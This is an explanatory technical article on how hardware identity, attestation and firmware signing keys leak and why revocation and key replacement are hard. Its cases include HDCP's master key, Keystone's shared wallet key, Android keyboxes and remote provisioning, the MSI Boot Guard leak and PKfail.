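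Unlike ROCA, this method works on keys that have no flaw. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of data-centre GPUs could now break 1024-bit keys. Estonia's first identity cards used 1024-bit keys. Estonia moved to 2048-bit keys in 2011, a change that would have been impossible on a chip with a 1024-bit key burned into it.

In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026, the two AI companies announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

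Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break 2048-bit RSA, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026). Too little has been published for owners to tell whether a chip's identity key uses one of the weakened algorithms.

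Estonia could repair its cards in 2017 only because they could store new keys, their chips already supported a second algorithm, and a certificate authority was ready to certify the new keys. A chip that stores its private key in fuses may meet none of these conditions. Nobody can rewrite the fuses, the circuit that reads them may support only one algorithm, and the device certificate covers only the public key for that algorithm. The code that checks the manufacturer's firmware signatures at start-up is often permanent too, so an attacker who broke the signature algorithm could install their own firmware.

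A chip with a random seed in its fuses can be easier to move to a new algorithm. If its firmware can read the seed, an update could add the algorithm and compute a new key pair, much as a TPM does when it receives a new template. The manufacturer would still have to certify the new public key. The chip could authenticate that key by signing it with the old one, but only while the old algorithm is secure. Once attackers can compute old private keys, they can also produce valid signatures on new public keys. The change therefore has to come before the old algorithm is broken, unless the owner returns each chip to a trusted workshop or the factory certified a second key, under a different algorithm, from the start.

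A key register would not solve this problem, because an attacker who can compute private keys from public ones could use the register to clone every chip listed in it.

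## HDCP and Keystone wallets: secrets on which every device depends

HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection) encrypts the video signal between a disc player or computer and a screen. Intel developed it to stop people copying films from the cable. Every licensed device has its own identity key, and the licensing authority computes all of these keys from one master secret. In September 2010 someone published that secret, which lets anyone work out a device's private key from its public one.

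Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices that keep the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency offline. All of its wallets use the same secret key to prove they are genuine, and in October 2026 the company admitted that an attacker had obtained it.

### How two HDCP devices agree on a number

HDCP's master secret is a square table of numbers, the matrix S. The authority gives each device a public vector v, which is a list of zeros and ones, and a private vector u:

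u = S × v

Suppose S has rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 5) and (3, 5, 6), and all sums are modulo 10, so only the last digit counts. The authority finds a device's private vector by adding the columns of S where the public vector has a one.

| Device | Public vector | Private vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | (3, 6, 8) |
| B | (0, 1, 1) | (5, 9, 1) |

When A and B connect, they exchange public vectors. Each then multiplies its own private vector by the other's public vector, entry by entry, and adds the results:

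A: 3×0 + 6×1 + 8×1 = 14, which leaves 4

B: 5×1 + 9×1 + 1×0 = 14, which leaves 4

The results match because S is symmetric, so the number in row 1, column 2 equals the number in row 2, column 1, and the same holds for every other mirrored pair. A and B add up mirrored entries and therefore get the same total. An eavesdropper sees both public vectors but needs a private one to compute the shared result, 4. A device with an invented private vector would normally get a different number, and the connection would fail.

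In the real HDCP system, each vector has 40 entries. Exactly 20 entries of a public vector are 1, and each entry of a private vector is a 56-bit number. The player also sends a random number, and the screen shows that its keys are valid by returning a short value computed from the random number and the shared number. Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2003), the official specification, combines this check with video encryption and a list of revoked devices.

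The designers chose this arithmetic because it needed little circuitry. According to *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, they told Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues that HDCP had to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic units of a circuit. A circuit for RSA cryptography needed about 18,000 at the time.

### Forty device keys reveal the master secret

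In 2001 Crosby and colleagues showed that HDCP's simple arithmetic exposes the master secret, S. Subtracting one device's public vector from another's, and doing the same with their private vectors, produces another matching pair. An attacker with enough pairs can therefore calculate S.

Suppose that the attacker has the keys of A, B and a third device, C, with the public vector (0, 0, 1) and the private vector (3, 5, 6). C's private vector is the third column of S. The attacker subtracts it from B's private vector to get the second column, (2, 4, 5), then subtracts the second column from A's private vector to get the first, (1, 2, 3), and now has the whole matrix.

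In the real system this takes 40 pairs, if their public vectors are sufficiently independent. In simulations, 40 random devices were enough about 30 percent of the time, 44 devices 94 percent of the time, and 50 almost always. Devices give out their public vectors freely, so an attacker could check that a set would work before extracting any private keys. The final computation took seconds on a desktop computer. The researchers also proved that the authority could not prevent the attack by choosing its keys differently.

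An attacker could get the 40 keys by opening devices, reverse-engineering video software, or buying them. Under the licence agreement, a manufacturer paid $16,000 for 10,000 key pairs, so 50 of them cost the equivalent of $80. Rolf Blom described a similar scheme in the 1980s and recognised at once that users could pool their keys to break it. One remedy Crosby listed in an earlier note on HDCP was to issue no more than 39 public vectors in total. A mass-market product could have used this remedy only if huge numbers of devices shared each key.

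The film industry kept HDCP despite the published flaw. In *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (Princeton CITP, 2006), the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that, as far as he could tell, the flaw had not changed Hollywood's plans.

### Why the revocation list stopped working

In September 2010 an anonymous person posted what appeared to be the master key online. Intel's spokesman Tom Waldrop confirmed in TechRadar's *Intel* that the company had tested it and found that device keys derived from it worked with genuine ones. Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* calls this a theft, but Waldrop said only that Intel was investigating how someone "might have obtained" or "determined" the key. The 2001 paper had already shown how to get the key without breaking into the authority.

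HDCP's revocation list was meant to handle leaks of individual devices' keys. Players had to refuse any screen whose public vector was on the list, and the authority could add a vector if the matching private key leaked or if the US National Security Agency asked. If someone copied one screen's key into a thousand recorders, a single entry would block all of them, along with the original screen.

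The revocation list can't stop someone who has the master key. In the small example, the attacker can choose the unused public vector (1, 0, 1) and compute its private vector, (4, 7, 9). When a device with these vectors connects to A, both sides get 1, so A accepts it. The authority can revoke the new vector once it finds out about it, but the attacker can then choose another. A real HDCP public vector has 20 ones among 40 places, so there are about 138 billion possible vectors.

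A key register would block most of these forged identities, but the attacker could still clone any genuine screen by computing its private vector. Crosby and colleagues considered a similar defence, in which the authority signs every public vector, and concluded that it would prevent attackers from forging new keys but not from eavesdropping or cloning.

They also described a fake receiver that answers each player with that player's own public vector. The player would refuse only if its own vector were on the revocation list.

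Intel pointed to other obstacles. Waldrop said that someone would have to build the keys into hardware, and TechSpot quotes an Intel spokesperson as saying that several hundred licensees would go on using HDCP and that there were legal remedies against anyone selling a device to get around it. Felten thought this largely realistic. In Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, he called HDCP "a dead letter" for security but expected mainstream manufacturers to keep paying for licences. A counterfeiter who hides his identity has much less to lose than a legitimate television maker, which has contracts to honour and products that a court can block.

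The later version of HDCP uses conventional public-key cryptography. According to Intel's *HDCP 2.3 RX Architecture*, each receiver has an RSA private key and a certificate, so extracting one receiver's key does not help an attacker compute another's. All devices still share one secret constant (Granite River Labs, 2021), but an attacker who had it would also need a certified RSA key to pose as a licensed receiver.

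Changing the master key was not a practical fix for the older devices. If a player had keys derived from a new master key and a screen had keys derived from the old one, they would compute different numbers and could not connect. The authority would have had to replace the keys in every player and screen, and manufacturers had built those keys into the products.

### The key that all Keystone wallets shared

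A counterfeit hardware wallet could steal all the cryptocurrency its owner entrusts to it, so buyers have good reason to check that their wallets are genuine. Keystone provides a web page for this. The owner scans a QR code on the page with the wallet, then types in the verification code that the wallet displays.

The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) traced the process in Keystone's open-source firmware. The barcode contains the encrypted code, which the wallet decrypts with its stored key. A correct code therefore shows that the device has the key. In the steps that Keystone publishes, the owner never tells the page which wallet they have, so any genuine wallet must be able to decrypt the code. This is probably why they all needed the same key.

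Keystone's *Device Verification Guarantee* had promised owners more than this, stating that a wallet that passes verification has genuine, untampered hardware and firmware. The company had also described a safer design for an earlier model. According to Kim's *Web Authentication*, each wallet in that design had its own key pair, and Keystone's server stored only the public key, which is useless to a counterfeiter.

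On 20 October 2026 Keystone discovered that an intruder had got into its website through a flaw in another company's monitoring tool. It blocked the intruder the same day. On 24 October it told customers that the intruder had taken their shipping details, and two days later it admitted that the intruder had also taken the verification key. It has not said where it stored the key.

The two thefts are more dangerous together because the intruder also took 25,964 purchase records with names, addresses and orders, so a counterfeiter would know who owned a Keystone and where to send a fake replacement. Keystone warned customers about impostors offering replacement devices. One customer had reported a scam call using Keystone order details about 18 hours before the company confirmed the breach (Harrison, 2026, *Keystone to destroy almost 19,000 wallets after device key leak*). By 27 October, Keystone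 had reported no counterfeit wallets and no stolen cryptocurrency.

The key is not used to generate or store the owner's cryptocurrency keys, so wallets already in use remained as safe as before. But Keystone had written the verification key into memory that can be written only once, and the firmware does not accept a second key. The company decided to destroy its 18,835 unsold wallets and put a new key in all future ones.

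### A delivery date in place of a cryptographic check

Keystone's advice for wallets already sold depends on the delivery date. Owners can treat a wallet that arrived before 20 October as genuine if it passes the check. If a wallet with the old key arrived later, Keystone "cannot completely rule out the possibility that it is counterfeit", even if it passes, and advises the owner to contact the company before using it.

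The stolen key works equally well on both sides of that date, so the advice depends on an assumption about the thief:

date of first theft + time to build and deliver a counterfeit > 20 October

Keystone noticed the intrusion on 20 October but has not said when the intruder first got in. If the intruder took the key a few days before that date, Keystone's advice is reasonable, because a counterfeiter would still have needed time to obtain convincing hardware, load the key and ship the devices. But if the theft happened in the spring, counterfeits could have reached buyers throughout the summer, and buyers who followed the advice would trust them.

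The stolen customer records go back to 2024, but they don't show when the intruder first gained access. Keystone had failed to delete old records as promised, so an intruder who arrived in October 2026 could have copied them all in one visit.

Someone could also have taken the key from a wallet. In March 2026, researchers at OneKey, a competing wallet maker, found a flaw in the Keystone 3 Pro during a joint audit with Keystone. OneKey's *ANZEN Research* (2026) reports that the flaw let them read the wallet's write-once memory. An attacker needed the device, its PIN and the user's approval for a USB connection. These conditions make it hard to rob a stranger this way, but anyone who bought a wallet to take it apart would have met them all.

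Keystone fixed the flaw on 1 April, and the two companies found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. OneKey's researchers were trying to obtain the owner's recovery phrase, and they do not report extracting the verification key. It is therefore only a possibility that someone copied the key before the website breach, but Keystone's advice does not account for this, and an investigation of the website could not rule it out.

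A delivery date is also much easier to fake than a signature. Someone who ordered a wallet directly from Keystone knows when it arrived, but a second-hand buyer has to rely on the seller, who can falsely claim that a new counterfeit arrived in 2025. For wallets that arrived after the cutoff, Keystone's support staff need evidence other than the shared key, such as sales records. Those records could show that the company shipped a wallet to a particular customer, but not whether someone swapped it on the way.

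### How many devices an attacker has to open

Each HDCP device contained only part of the information needed to compute the master secret, so an attacker needed about 40 of them, whereas one Keystone wallet was enough because every wallet contained the entire verification secret. Guarding the original would not have been enough for either company, because customers had the same information in their homes and an attacker could extract it from whichever devices were least secure.

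Every Swissbit iShield Key 1, a small security key for logging in to computer systems, used the same batch key to prove its model. Swissbit says it typically changes such a key after at least 100,000 units, but it had never changed this one. Germany's cybersecurity agency found that an attacker could recover the key from a single unpatched device. A firmware update did not solve the problem, because updated devices still used the same key. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2025-01* (2025) told organisations to stop relying on that key to recognise newly registered devices. Smaller batches would have limited the damage, as in Android phones, where revoking one leaked batch key leaves the other batches usable.

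Rewritable memory alone would not have solved Keystone's problem. The company could have sent a new key over the internet, but it would first have had to verify that each wallet requesting one was genuine. Its only cryptographic check relied on the stolen key, so a counterfeit could have passed the check and received a new key too. Separate identity keys and a key register would have given Keystone another way to recognise genuine wallets.

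## Android phones: leaked factory keys and the move to remote provisioning

Keystone put the same verification key in every wallet, so one theft compromised them all. Google limited that risk on Android by giving each batch of at least 100,000 phones its own secret key. Keys still leaked from phone makers, and Google is now phasing out batch keys in favour of a system in which factories register only public keys.

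Android phones use these keys for attestation. A bank, for example, may want to know that its app keeps a customer's payment key in the phone's secure hardware (a protected area of the main processor or a separate secure element) and that the phone runs unmodified software. The secure hardware generates the payment key, then uses its attestation key to sign a certificate describing the payment key, the app and the operating system. The bank's server checks the chain of signatures from that certificate up to Google's root certificate.

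Many apps instead use Play Integrity, a Google service that helps them detect modified or fake devices. Google reports that apps and games use it for more than 20 billion checks a day, and that the service added signals from the secure hardware in 2025.

### One key for 100,000 phones

*Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) says that phone makers had to put a batch key supplied by Google on each phone with Android 8.0 or later. Google sent the secret keys to the phone makers, which injected them on the production line, so at least two companies had each key before it was installed on a phone. Google's white paper *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) concedes that this process was complex and risked mismanagement of the keys.

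Each batch of at least 100,000 phones shared a key to protect privacy, so that a signature couldn't be traced to a single phone. But when a batch key leaks, Google can revoke it only for every phone in the batch.

If a maker sells 10 million phones and each batch of 100,000 shares a key, it needs 100 keys, and revoking one disables attestation on 1 percent of the phones. With batches of 1,000, a revocation would affect only 1,000 owners, but every attestation would narrow the phone down to one of 1,000, and the owner's city and phone model might then be enough to identify it. Smaller batches also help only if keys leak one at a time. If a factory leaks a file containing every key, all 10 million phones are compromised, whatever the batch size.

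The owner of a phone with a revoked key has usually done nothing wrong, but apps that require attestation may reject the phone. The owner often can't fix this because, according to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, older phones with factory keys don't support changing the key. Google usually delays a revocation if the affected phones can securely receive new keys. It also considers how many phones the revocation would affect, so a thief may be able to use a key for longer if many honest owners share it.

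### How the key files leaked

A keybox is the file that carries an attestation key and its certificates into a phone. *Leaked Keyboxes*, by A-SIT Plus, a company that makes software for checking attestations, explains that many phone makers encrypted the keybox so that only one particular phone's secure hardware could read it, which made a stolen copy useless to the thief.

Android's provisioning code and suppliers' test tools can often import unencrypted keys as well as encrypted ones, so that engineers can work on prototypes. If a phone is sold with an unencrypted key, anyone who gets access to its files can copy the key. Google forbids selling such phones, but A-SIT Plus notes that Google cannot practically automate all the checks, so it relies partly on audits and the makers' own assurances.

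Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) describes another kind of leak, in which a manufacturer puts a keybox in a firmware update and also publishes the keys to decrypt it. Skilled attackers can also exploit flaws in the secure hardware to extract keys from finished phones. Neither Guardsquare, which sells app protection, nor A-SIT Plus names the manufacturers or estimates how many keys leaked in each way. This makes it hard to tell how many leaks more careful factories would have prevented.

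Leaked keyboxes circulate in forums, chat groups and add-ons for modified phones. To delay revocation, the people sharing them keep changing where they post them and the file format. Some sell them, but A-SIT Plus considers many of these offers scams, because Google has already revoked the key or will do so soon after the sale. Some sellers advertise "VIP" keyboxes that supposedly last for months or years, but A-SIT Plus advises scepticism unless there is independent evidence.

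A-SIT Plus also warns against assuming that every factory key could leak. Many phone makers followed the rules, and a properly encrypted keybox is little easier to steal than a key injected directly into the hardware.

### The list of revoked keys

Google originally put the address of a revocation list in each attestation certificate. Barnes and Willden found that system too inflexible, and in 2019 Google replaced it with a single public list at a fixed web address. Each entry gives a certificate's serial number and its status, which can be "revoked" (permanent) or "suspended" (temporary, much like a certificate on hold in NVIDIA's revocation service). An entry can also give a reason, such as a compromised key or a software flaw.

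Google's documentation doesn't include the number of entries on the list or their growth over time. A count would also be a poor measure of the damage, because one entry can cover a batch of 100,000 phones. The format lets Google remove expired certificates, so the list could shrink even while keys kept leaking.

Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestations from phones in use, searching social media and other public sites, and receiving reports from researchers. A server that checks the signatures but not Google's revocation list will keep accepting a leaked key long after Google has revoked it.

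Verifiers also have to check which root the certificates lead to. Phones that launched with Android versions before 7.0 may produce attestations in the same format, signed with a key published in Android's source code. Anyone can sign with that key, so Google tells verifiers not to treat those attestations as evidence of secure hardware.

### What a leaked key allowed, and for how long

Someone with a leaked key can make a modified phone look genuine. The key lets them sign a certificate stating that the phone runs approved software and keeps its keys in secure hardware, when neither is true. It does not unlock other people's phones or reveal the data on them.

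Many people use leaked keys so they can modify their own phones and still run apps that block modified phones. A-SIT Plus thinks the keys are poorly suited to mass fraud, because criminals would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys and could trick people more cheaply with fake messages. It concludes that in most deployments leaked keyboxes have "surprisingly little security impact".

Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) gives a more alarming account, in which criminals use leaked keys to defeat the online identity checks that banks run on new customers. Both accounts could be right, since a fraudster opening bank accounts needs far fewer phones than someone spreading malware to thousands of people. But Licel sells a service that detects leaked keys, and it gives no figures for the fraud.

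How long a leaked key works depends on three delays:

usable time = time until Google finds the leak + time until it revokes the key + time until verifiers get the new list

Google says it typically revokes a key within several days of discovering the leak. A-SIT Plus cites reports from the phone-modifying community that traded keys commonly last "days to a couple of weeks". Licel claims to see criminals using keyboxes two months before revocation on average. These figures can all be true if fraudsters keep their keys private, because Google counts only from when it discovers the leak. Licel's average covers only the keys it detected, so it may not be typical.

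The last delay can add weeks for a verifier without an internet connection. *Store certificate revocation status locally*, a change to Android's code by Chan, lets an offline verifier accept certificates it has checked against the revocation list in the past 30 days. If Google revoked a key the day after a check, the verifier could keep accepting it for another four weeks.

According to Guardsquare, some attackers try to prolong the first delay by keeping the key on a phone they control, which signs requests that customers' phones send over the internet. The customers get valid attestations but never see the key, so they can't post it where Google might find it. Guardsquare recommends looking for inconsistencies, such as a key from one manufacturer's batch turning up on another manufacturer's phone. A key copied to a phone of the same model is harder to spot, because thousands of genuine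 phones also sign with that key.

### How remote provisioning works

Google introduced remote key provisioning in Android 12. Factories no longer receive secret attestation keys, and each phone gets its certificates over the internet after the sale. Google's white paper describes the process:

1. Each phone has a unique device secret, from which its secure hardware computes a device key pair. The manufacturer registers the public key with Google, or a certificate from the manufacturer vouches for it.
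2. In use, the secure hardware generates several attestation key pairs. It puts the public keys in a request and signs the request with the device key.
3. A program in Android sends the request to Google's server.
4. The server checks the signature and that the device key is one it recognises, then signs short-lived certificates for the attestation keys. The phone stores them for later use.
5. When an app requests an attestation, Android assigns it one of the certified keys. Other apps on the phone get different keys.

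The private keys never leave the secure hardware, and the phone currently replaces its attestation keys every 14 days. Two apps can't recognise the same phone by comparing keys, and a single app can't recognise it by its key once that key has been replaced. Google therefore no longer needs to put the same key on thousands of phones to protect users' privacy.

The short lifetimes also make it easier to deal with a compromised phone. Google can stop signing certificates for it and let the existing ones expire, without revoking a whole batch. If Google does not want to wait, it can add that phone's certificate to the revocation list.

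The change has taken longer than Google first planned. XDA Developers' *Google's Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* reported an early deadline in its title, and A-SIT Plus writes that Android 15 requires remote provisioning. But according to Google's current documentation, it was still optional in Android 15, and only phones launching with Android 16 must use it exclusively. Phones with factory keys will therefore remain in use for years, and services that reject these phones will shut out honest owners.

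### The register and its operator

Remote provisioning removes the files of shared secrets that factories could lose. The goal stated in Android's design document, in a copy hosted by Unplugged, is a system where only the phone's secure components manage private keys. The server still relies on information from manufacturers to determine which phones are genuine and therefore which device public keys to trust.

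A dishonest factory worker could generate 1,000 key pairs on an ordinary computer and add the public keys to the list for Google. The server would then certify 1,000 phones that do not exist. To detect this, the manufacturer would have to compare the list with the phones it had made. As in Estonia, a public key also doesn't show whether the factory kept a copy of the secret behind it.

Google's white paper describes the server as a translator that turns manufacturers' claims into certificates without changing the security behind them. In a newer version of the system, if the secure element's manufacturer has vouched for it with its own root key, Google records this in the certificate, so a verifier no longer has to rely on the phone maker alone for that claim.

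Google also separates its servers to protect privacy. According to Google (2022), the server that checks a phone's device key does not see the attestation keys in the request, so Google can't trace an attestation key back to the phone that requested it. Google (2022) also says the system keeps no permanent record of what it signs. If a stolen attestation key appeared on a forum, Google could revoke its certificate but would need another way to identify which phone to stop serving. Until it did, a thief who had extracted that phone's device secret could request more certificates.

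Remote provisioning still involves a conflict between privacy and containment, though a milder one than before. A leak affects one phone instead of 100,000, but the measures that prevent Google from tracking a phone also make it harder to find the one that leaked. Services can help by watching for the same attestation key on clearly different phones, which Guardsquare points out should never happen with remote provisioning because each key belongs to one device.

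Relaying also still works with remote provisioning. If a flaw lets a phone run modified software while its secure hardware reports that the software is intact, Google's server will keep certifying the phone's keys. That phone can then answer attestation requests for many other phones. Guardsquare knows of one such attack that works on several models with remote provisioning.

All of these phones depend on Google, which runs the server and could certify a key that belongs to no phone. It could also have done so under the old system, when it supplied the batch keys. Independent auditors check Google's server operations under WebTrust, a set of standards for certificate authorities, but these audits don't cover the factories that supply the public keys.

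A phone with remote provisioning also depends on Google's server to keep certifying its keys. If the server stops, the phone eventually fails attestation even if its chip is working correctly. Licel warns that services have to distinguish attackers from customers whose devices will never receive a renewed certificate.

Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, objects to an experimental Google service that would let companies block people who use independent versions of Android, many of whom do so to avoid tracking and advertising. A phone can contain a genuine, uncompromised chip and still fail such a check because of the software its owner chose.

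In principle, someone other than Google could run the server, because the secure hardware contains no Google address or certificate and software outside it decides where to send the request. But an alternative server would be useful only if banks and other verifiers trusted its root. Phone makers that don't ship Google's apps may set up their own attestation roots, but Google knows of none that has.

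### Replacing the root on phones already sold

In early 2026, Google introduced a new root key for attestation. It is an ECDSA key on the P-384 curve, whereas the old root is an RSA key. According to Google's documentation, the new root was to begin signing certificate chains on 1 February, and phones with remote provisioning were to use it exclusively by 10 April.

These phones could change roots without a repair or a new chip because they already fetch new certificates regularly. Google told those running verifiers to add the new root by January, and warned them not to download the list of trusted roots automatically each time they checked a phone, as this would create a security risk. According to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, any verifier that missed the April deadline now rejects most modern Android phones.

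Phones with factory keys that cannot be replaced stay on the old root indefinitely, so verifiers have to trust both. Google has extended the old root's life by issuing new certificates for the same key, as the validity dates in the certificates on its page show:

| Root key | Certificate valid from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | May 2016 | May 2026 |
| Same RSA key | November 2019 | November 2034 |
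| Same RSA key | November 2021 | November 2036 |
| Same RSA key | March 2022 | March 2042 |
| ECDSA P-384 | July 2025 | July 2035 |

The first certificate expired six weeks after the April deadline. Old phones can still pass verification because Google tells verifiers to look for the root's public key, which has not changed. The old key's latest certificate expires more than six years after the replacement key's certificate.

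This was a planned replacement. If someone had stolen the old root key, verifiers could not have safely gone on trusting both roots.

Google plans to add another root that uses ML-DSA, a signature algorithm designed to resist quantum computers. Google's *Security for the Quantum Era* describes Android 17 as the first step in moving attestation to such algorithms. The change has become more urgent because AI companies found weaknesses in current cryptography and reported them to the US government. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken. Schneier did not yet know the details, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

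Google has announced that Chrome will show full-page warnings from 15 March 2027 for websites whose certificates depend on a P-256 authority (Simons, 2026, *First Google and US govt, now GrapheneOS isn't playing around with security*). The developers of GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android, are moving many of their own certificates from P-256 to P-384 or to algorithms that resist quantum computers.

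Android's new attestation root already uses P-384. A phone with remote provisioning could receive certificates under another root at its next renewal, but Google would still have to register a new device key for the phone before attackers broke the old key's algorithm.

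## MSI and PKfail: leaked keys that sign firmware

A thief who has a firmware signing key can run his own firmware on a genuine chip. That firmware may be able to use the chip's identity key to sign a false report under the chip's real certificate. The thief can't use the signing key to impersonate a phone or a GPU from an ordinary computer, because the key doesn't identify a chip.

What the thief gains depends on how much of the chip the firmware controls. If the firmware can read the identity key, the thief can copy it and make a clone. If the firmware can only request signatures but controls what the report contains, the thief can insert the fingerprint of the approved firmware. If a separate circuit holds the key and computes the fingerprint, the thief can do neither.

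### Attestation keys that depend on the firmware

DICE takes this last approach by computing the attestation key from a hash of the firmware. Pigweed derives two secret values for the firmware:

attestation value = KDF(device secret, H(code, configuration, signing authority, mode, hidden inputs))

sealing value = KDF(device secret, H(signing authority, mode, hidden inputs))

The signing authority is typically a hash of the vendor's public signing key. The chip computes its attestation key from the first value. It uses the second to encrypt data for itself, and that formula leaves out the code so that the data stays readable after an update. A thief with the vendor's signing key would get these results:

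| Firmware | Attestation value | Sealing value |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's version 1 | A | S |
| Vendor's version 2 | B | S |
| Thief's version, with a valid signature | C | S |

The thief's firmware has no access to the device secret, so it cannot derive A or B, or sign as version 1 or 2. But it does receive S, so the thief can read whatever the chip encrypted with S.

The chip also issues a valid certificate for the key computed from C, and that certificate contains the true fingerprint of the thief's firmware. As with the H100, the verifier has to compare the fingerprint with the list of approved firmware to notice the change.

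DICE has other limits. The Trusted Computing Group allows manufacturers to update the part of the chip that does the computation, and those updates do not change the result. Anyone able to sign such an update could make the chip give altered firmware the value A. The group also warns that if approved firmware leaks its value, others may be able to impersonate the device. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) describes an attack that changes the code after the chip measures it, so the fingerprint is correct but out of date.

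A PC with a TPM has a different weakness. The TPM keeps its endorsement key away from the PC's firmware, but relies on that firmware to report what has started. Each piece of software sends the TPM a fingerprint of the next, and the TPM adds it to a register:

new register = H(old register, fingerprint)

The TPM signs the final value without verifying the fingerprints, so altered firmware at the start of the chain can send the approved fingerprints. Boot Guard, Intel's system for checking a PC's first firmware, can have the hardware record the fingerprint before the firmware runs, but *TPM GPIO fail* describes an attack on this mode too. In *A Bad Dream*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2018) also found ways to reset the registers of genuine TPMs and forge their contents.

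### The keys stolen from MSI

In April 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message attacked MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops and motherboards. According to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, the group demanded $4 million and later began publishing the stolen data, saying MSI had decided not to pay. The 1.5-terabyte archive contained firmware source code and private signing keys. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), who work at the firmware security company Binarly, count the leaked keys and the affected products in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*.

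| Type of key | Keys published | Products affected | What a thief could sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot Guard | 4 | 116 MSI devices | Firmware that passes the PC's first check |
| Firmware image signing | 27 | 57 MSI products | Firmware updates that the PC accepts as MSI's |
| Intel OEM key | 1 | 14 devices from several makers | Some firmware parts, and permission to debug the device |

Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) puts the number of products affected by the leaked Boot Guard keys at 166. Help Net Security's report from the time also gives 116, so 166 is probably a mistake. Binarly compared the firmware on MSI's website with earlier releases and concluded that the intruders had not planted malicious code in it.

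None of the leaked keys were chip identity keys. But Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* (2023) reports that researchers used the leaked Boot Guard keys to sign altered firmware for an MSI device and installed it. On the 57 products whose Boot Guard and update keys both leaked, anyone with administrator rights could install altered firmware like an official update. The altered firmware would remain even if the owner replaced the hard drive or reinstalled the operating system.

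MSI told customers to download firmware only from its own website. This advice helps owners who want genuine firmware, but it doesn't help a verifier who suspects the owner.

### Why MSI cannot replace the Boot Guard key

Boot Guard uses a chain of hashes and signatures, and the computer maker supplies the keys:

1. The chipset's fuses contain a hash of the maker's public root key.
2. The root key signs a key manifest, a small file with the hash of another public key, the boot policy key.
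3. The boot policy key signs a boot policy manifest, which contains the hash of the first block of firmware.
4. That block checks the rest of the firmware.

The archive contained the private keys for both manifests, so MSI would have to replace the root key as well as the boot policy key. If only the boot policy key had leaked, MSI could have created a new one and used the root key to sign a new key manifest, though its machines would also have had to refuse the old manifest.

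The hash of the root key is stored in fuses that the factory can write only once. *Intel® Boot Guard*, a technical guide, describes the two manifests as updatable and the hash as read-only. If MSI signed a new key manifest with a new root key, its hash would not match the one in the fuses and the check would fail. MSI's legitimate updates for these machines must therefore keep using the leaked key. Matrosov and Pagani found leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released as late as 2025.

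Intel responded in *Chips & Salsa Episode 59* that, to its knowledge, none of its production signing keys had leaked. The leaked Intel keys were test keys that Intel gives to computer makers, some of which had used them in finished products. This is consistent with Binarly's findings about MSI, since computer makers are supposed to generate their own Boot Guard keys.

Binarly objected that good instructions achieve little if nobody checks the products that ship. It had found the same Boot Guard key in machines from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel's own server business. That key came from an earlier leak in 2022, when someone put 6 gigabytes of firmware code on GitHub. According to Matrosov and Pagani, the leak included five Boot Guard keys and one key for another Intel component, and affected 47 products from the three companies.

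### PKfail: a test key in finished products

Once a PC's firmware is running, Secure Boot decides which operating system software may start. The holder of its top key, the platform key, can authorise other keys that can change the lists of allowed and forbidden software. Someone with administrator rights and the private platform key can therefore add their own software to the allowed list without turning Secure Boot off.

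American Megatrends International (AMI) supplies base firmware that many computer makers adapt. AMI included a test platform key in this firmware and apparently expected each maker to replace it. The name in the key's certificate was "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK", but many makers shipped the key anyway.

Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) searched tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade or so. More than 10 percent contained an untrusted platform key, as did 8 percent of those from the most recent four years. Binarly found 22 such keys in almost 850 device models. The oldest affected firmware dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024.

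Someone, apparently an employee of a firmware contractor, posted the private half of one key on GitHub. According to a news report quoted in *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024), this happened in December 2022, and more than 200 device models relied on the key. The file was encrypted with only a four-character password. It stayed online for at least four months before the person who posted it took it down, and Binarly was the first to report that it contained a platform key.

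Binarly also lists 364 products that used an AMI test key first seen in April 2018. This is probably the leaked key, because the leaked key first appears in Binarly's data in the same month. The key's certificate expired in November 2021, but makers were still releasing firmware with it in June 2024.

The industry had known about test keys in finished products since at least 2016, when the public catalogue of security flaws listed the problem. The number of affected firmware images fell between 2017 and 2020 and then rose again. In 2019 LVFS, a service that distributes firmware updates to Linux users, began searching firmware for the words "DO NOT TRUST", but the search missed keys stored in compressed form.

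Unlike a Boot Guard hash, a platform key is stored in rewritable memory, so owners can replace it. CERT/CC recommends installing the computer maker's firmware update and points to a tool from Microsoft and its partners for replacing the key. Some machines need that tool or a similar one, because Intel announced in *PKFail* (2024) that its products on Binarly's list were too old to receive updates.

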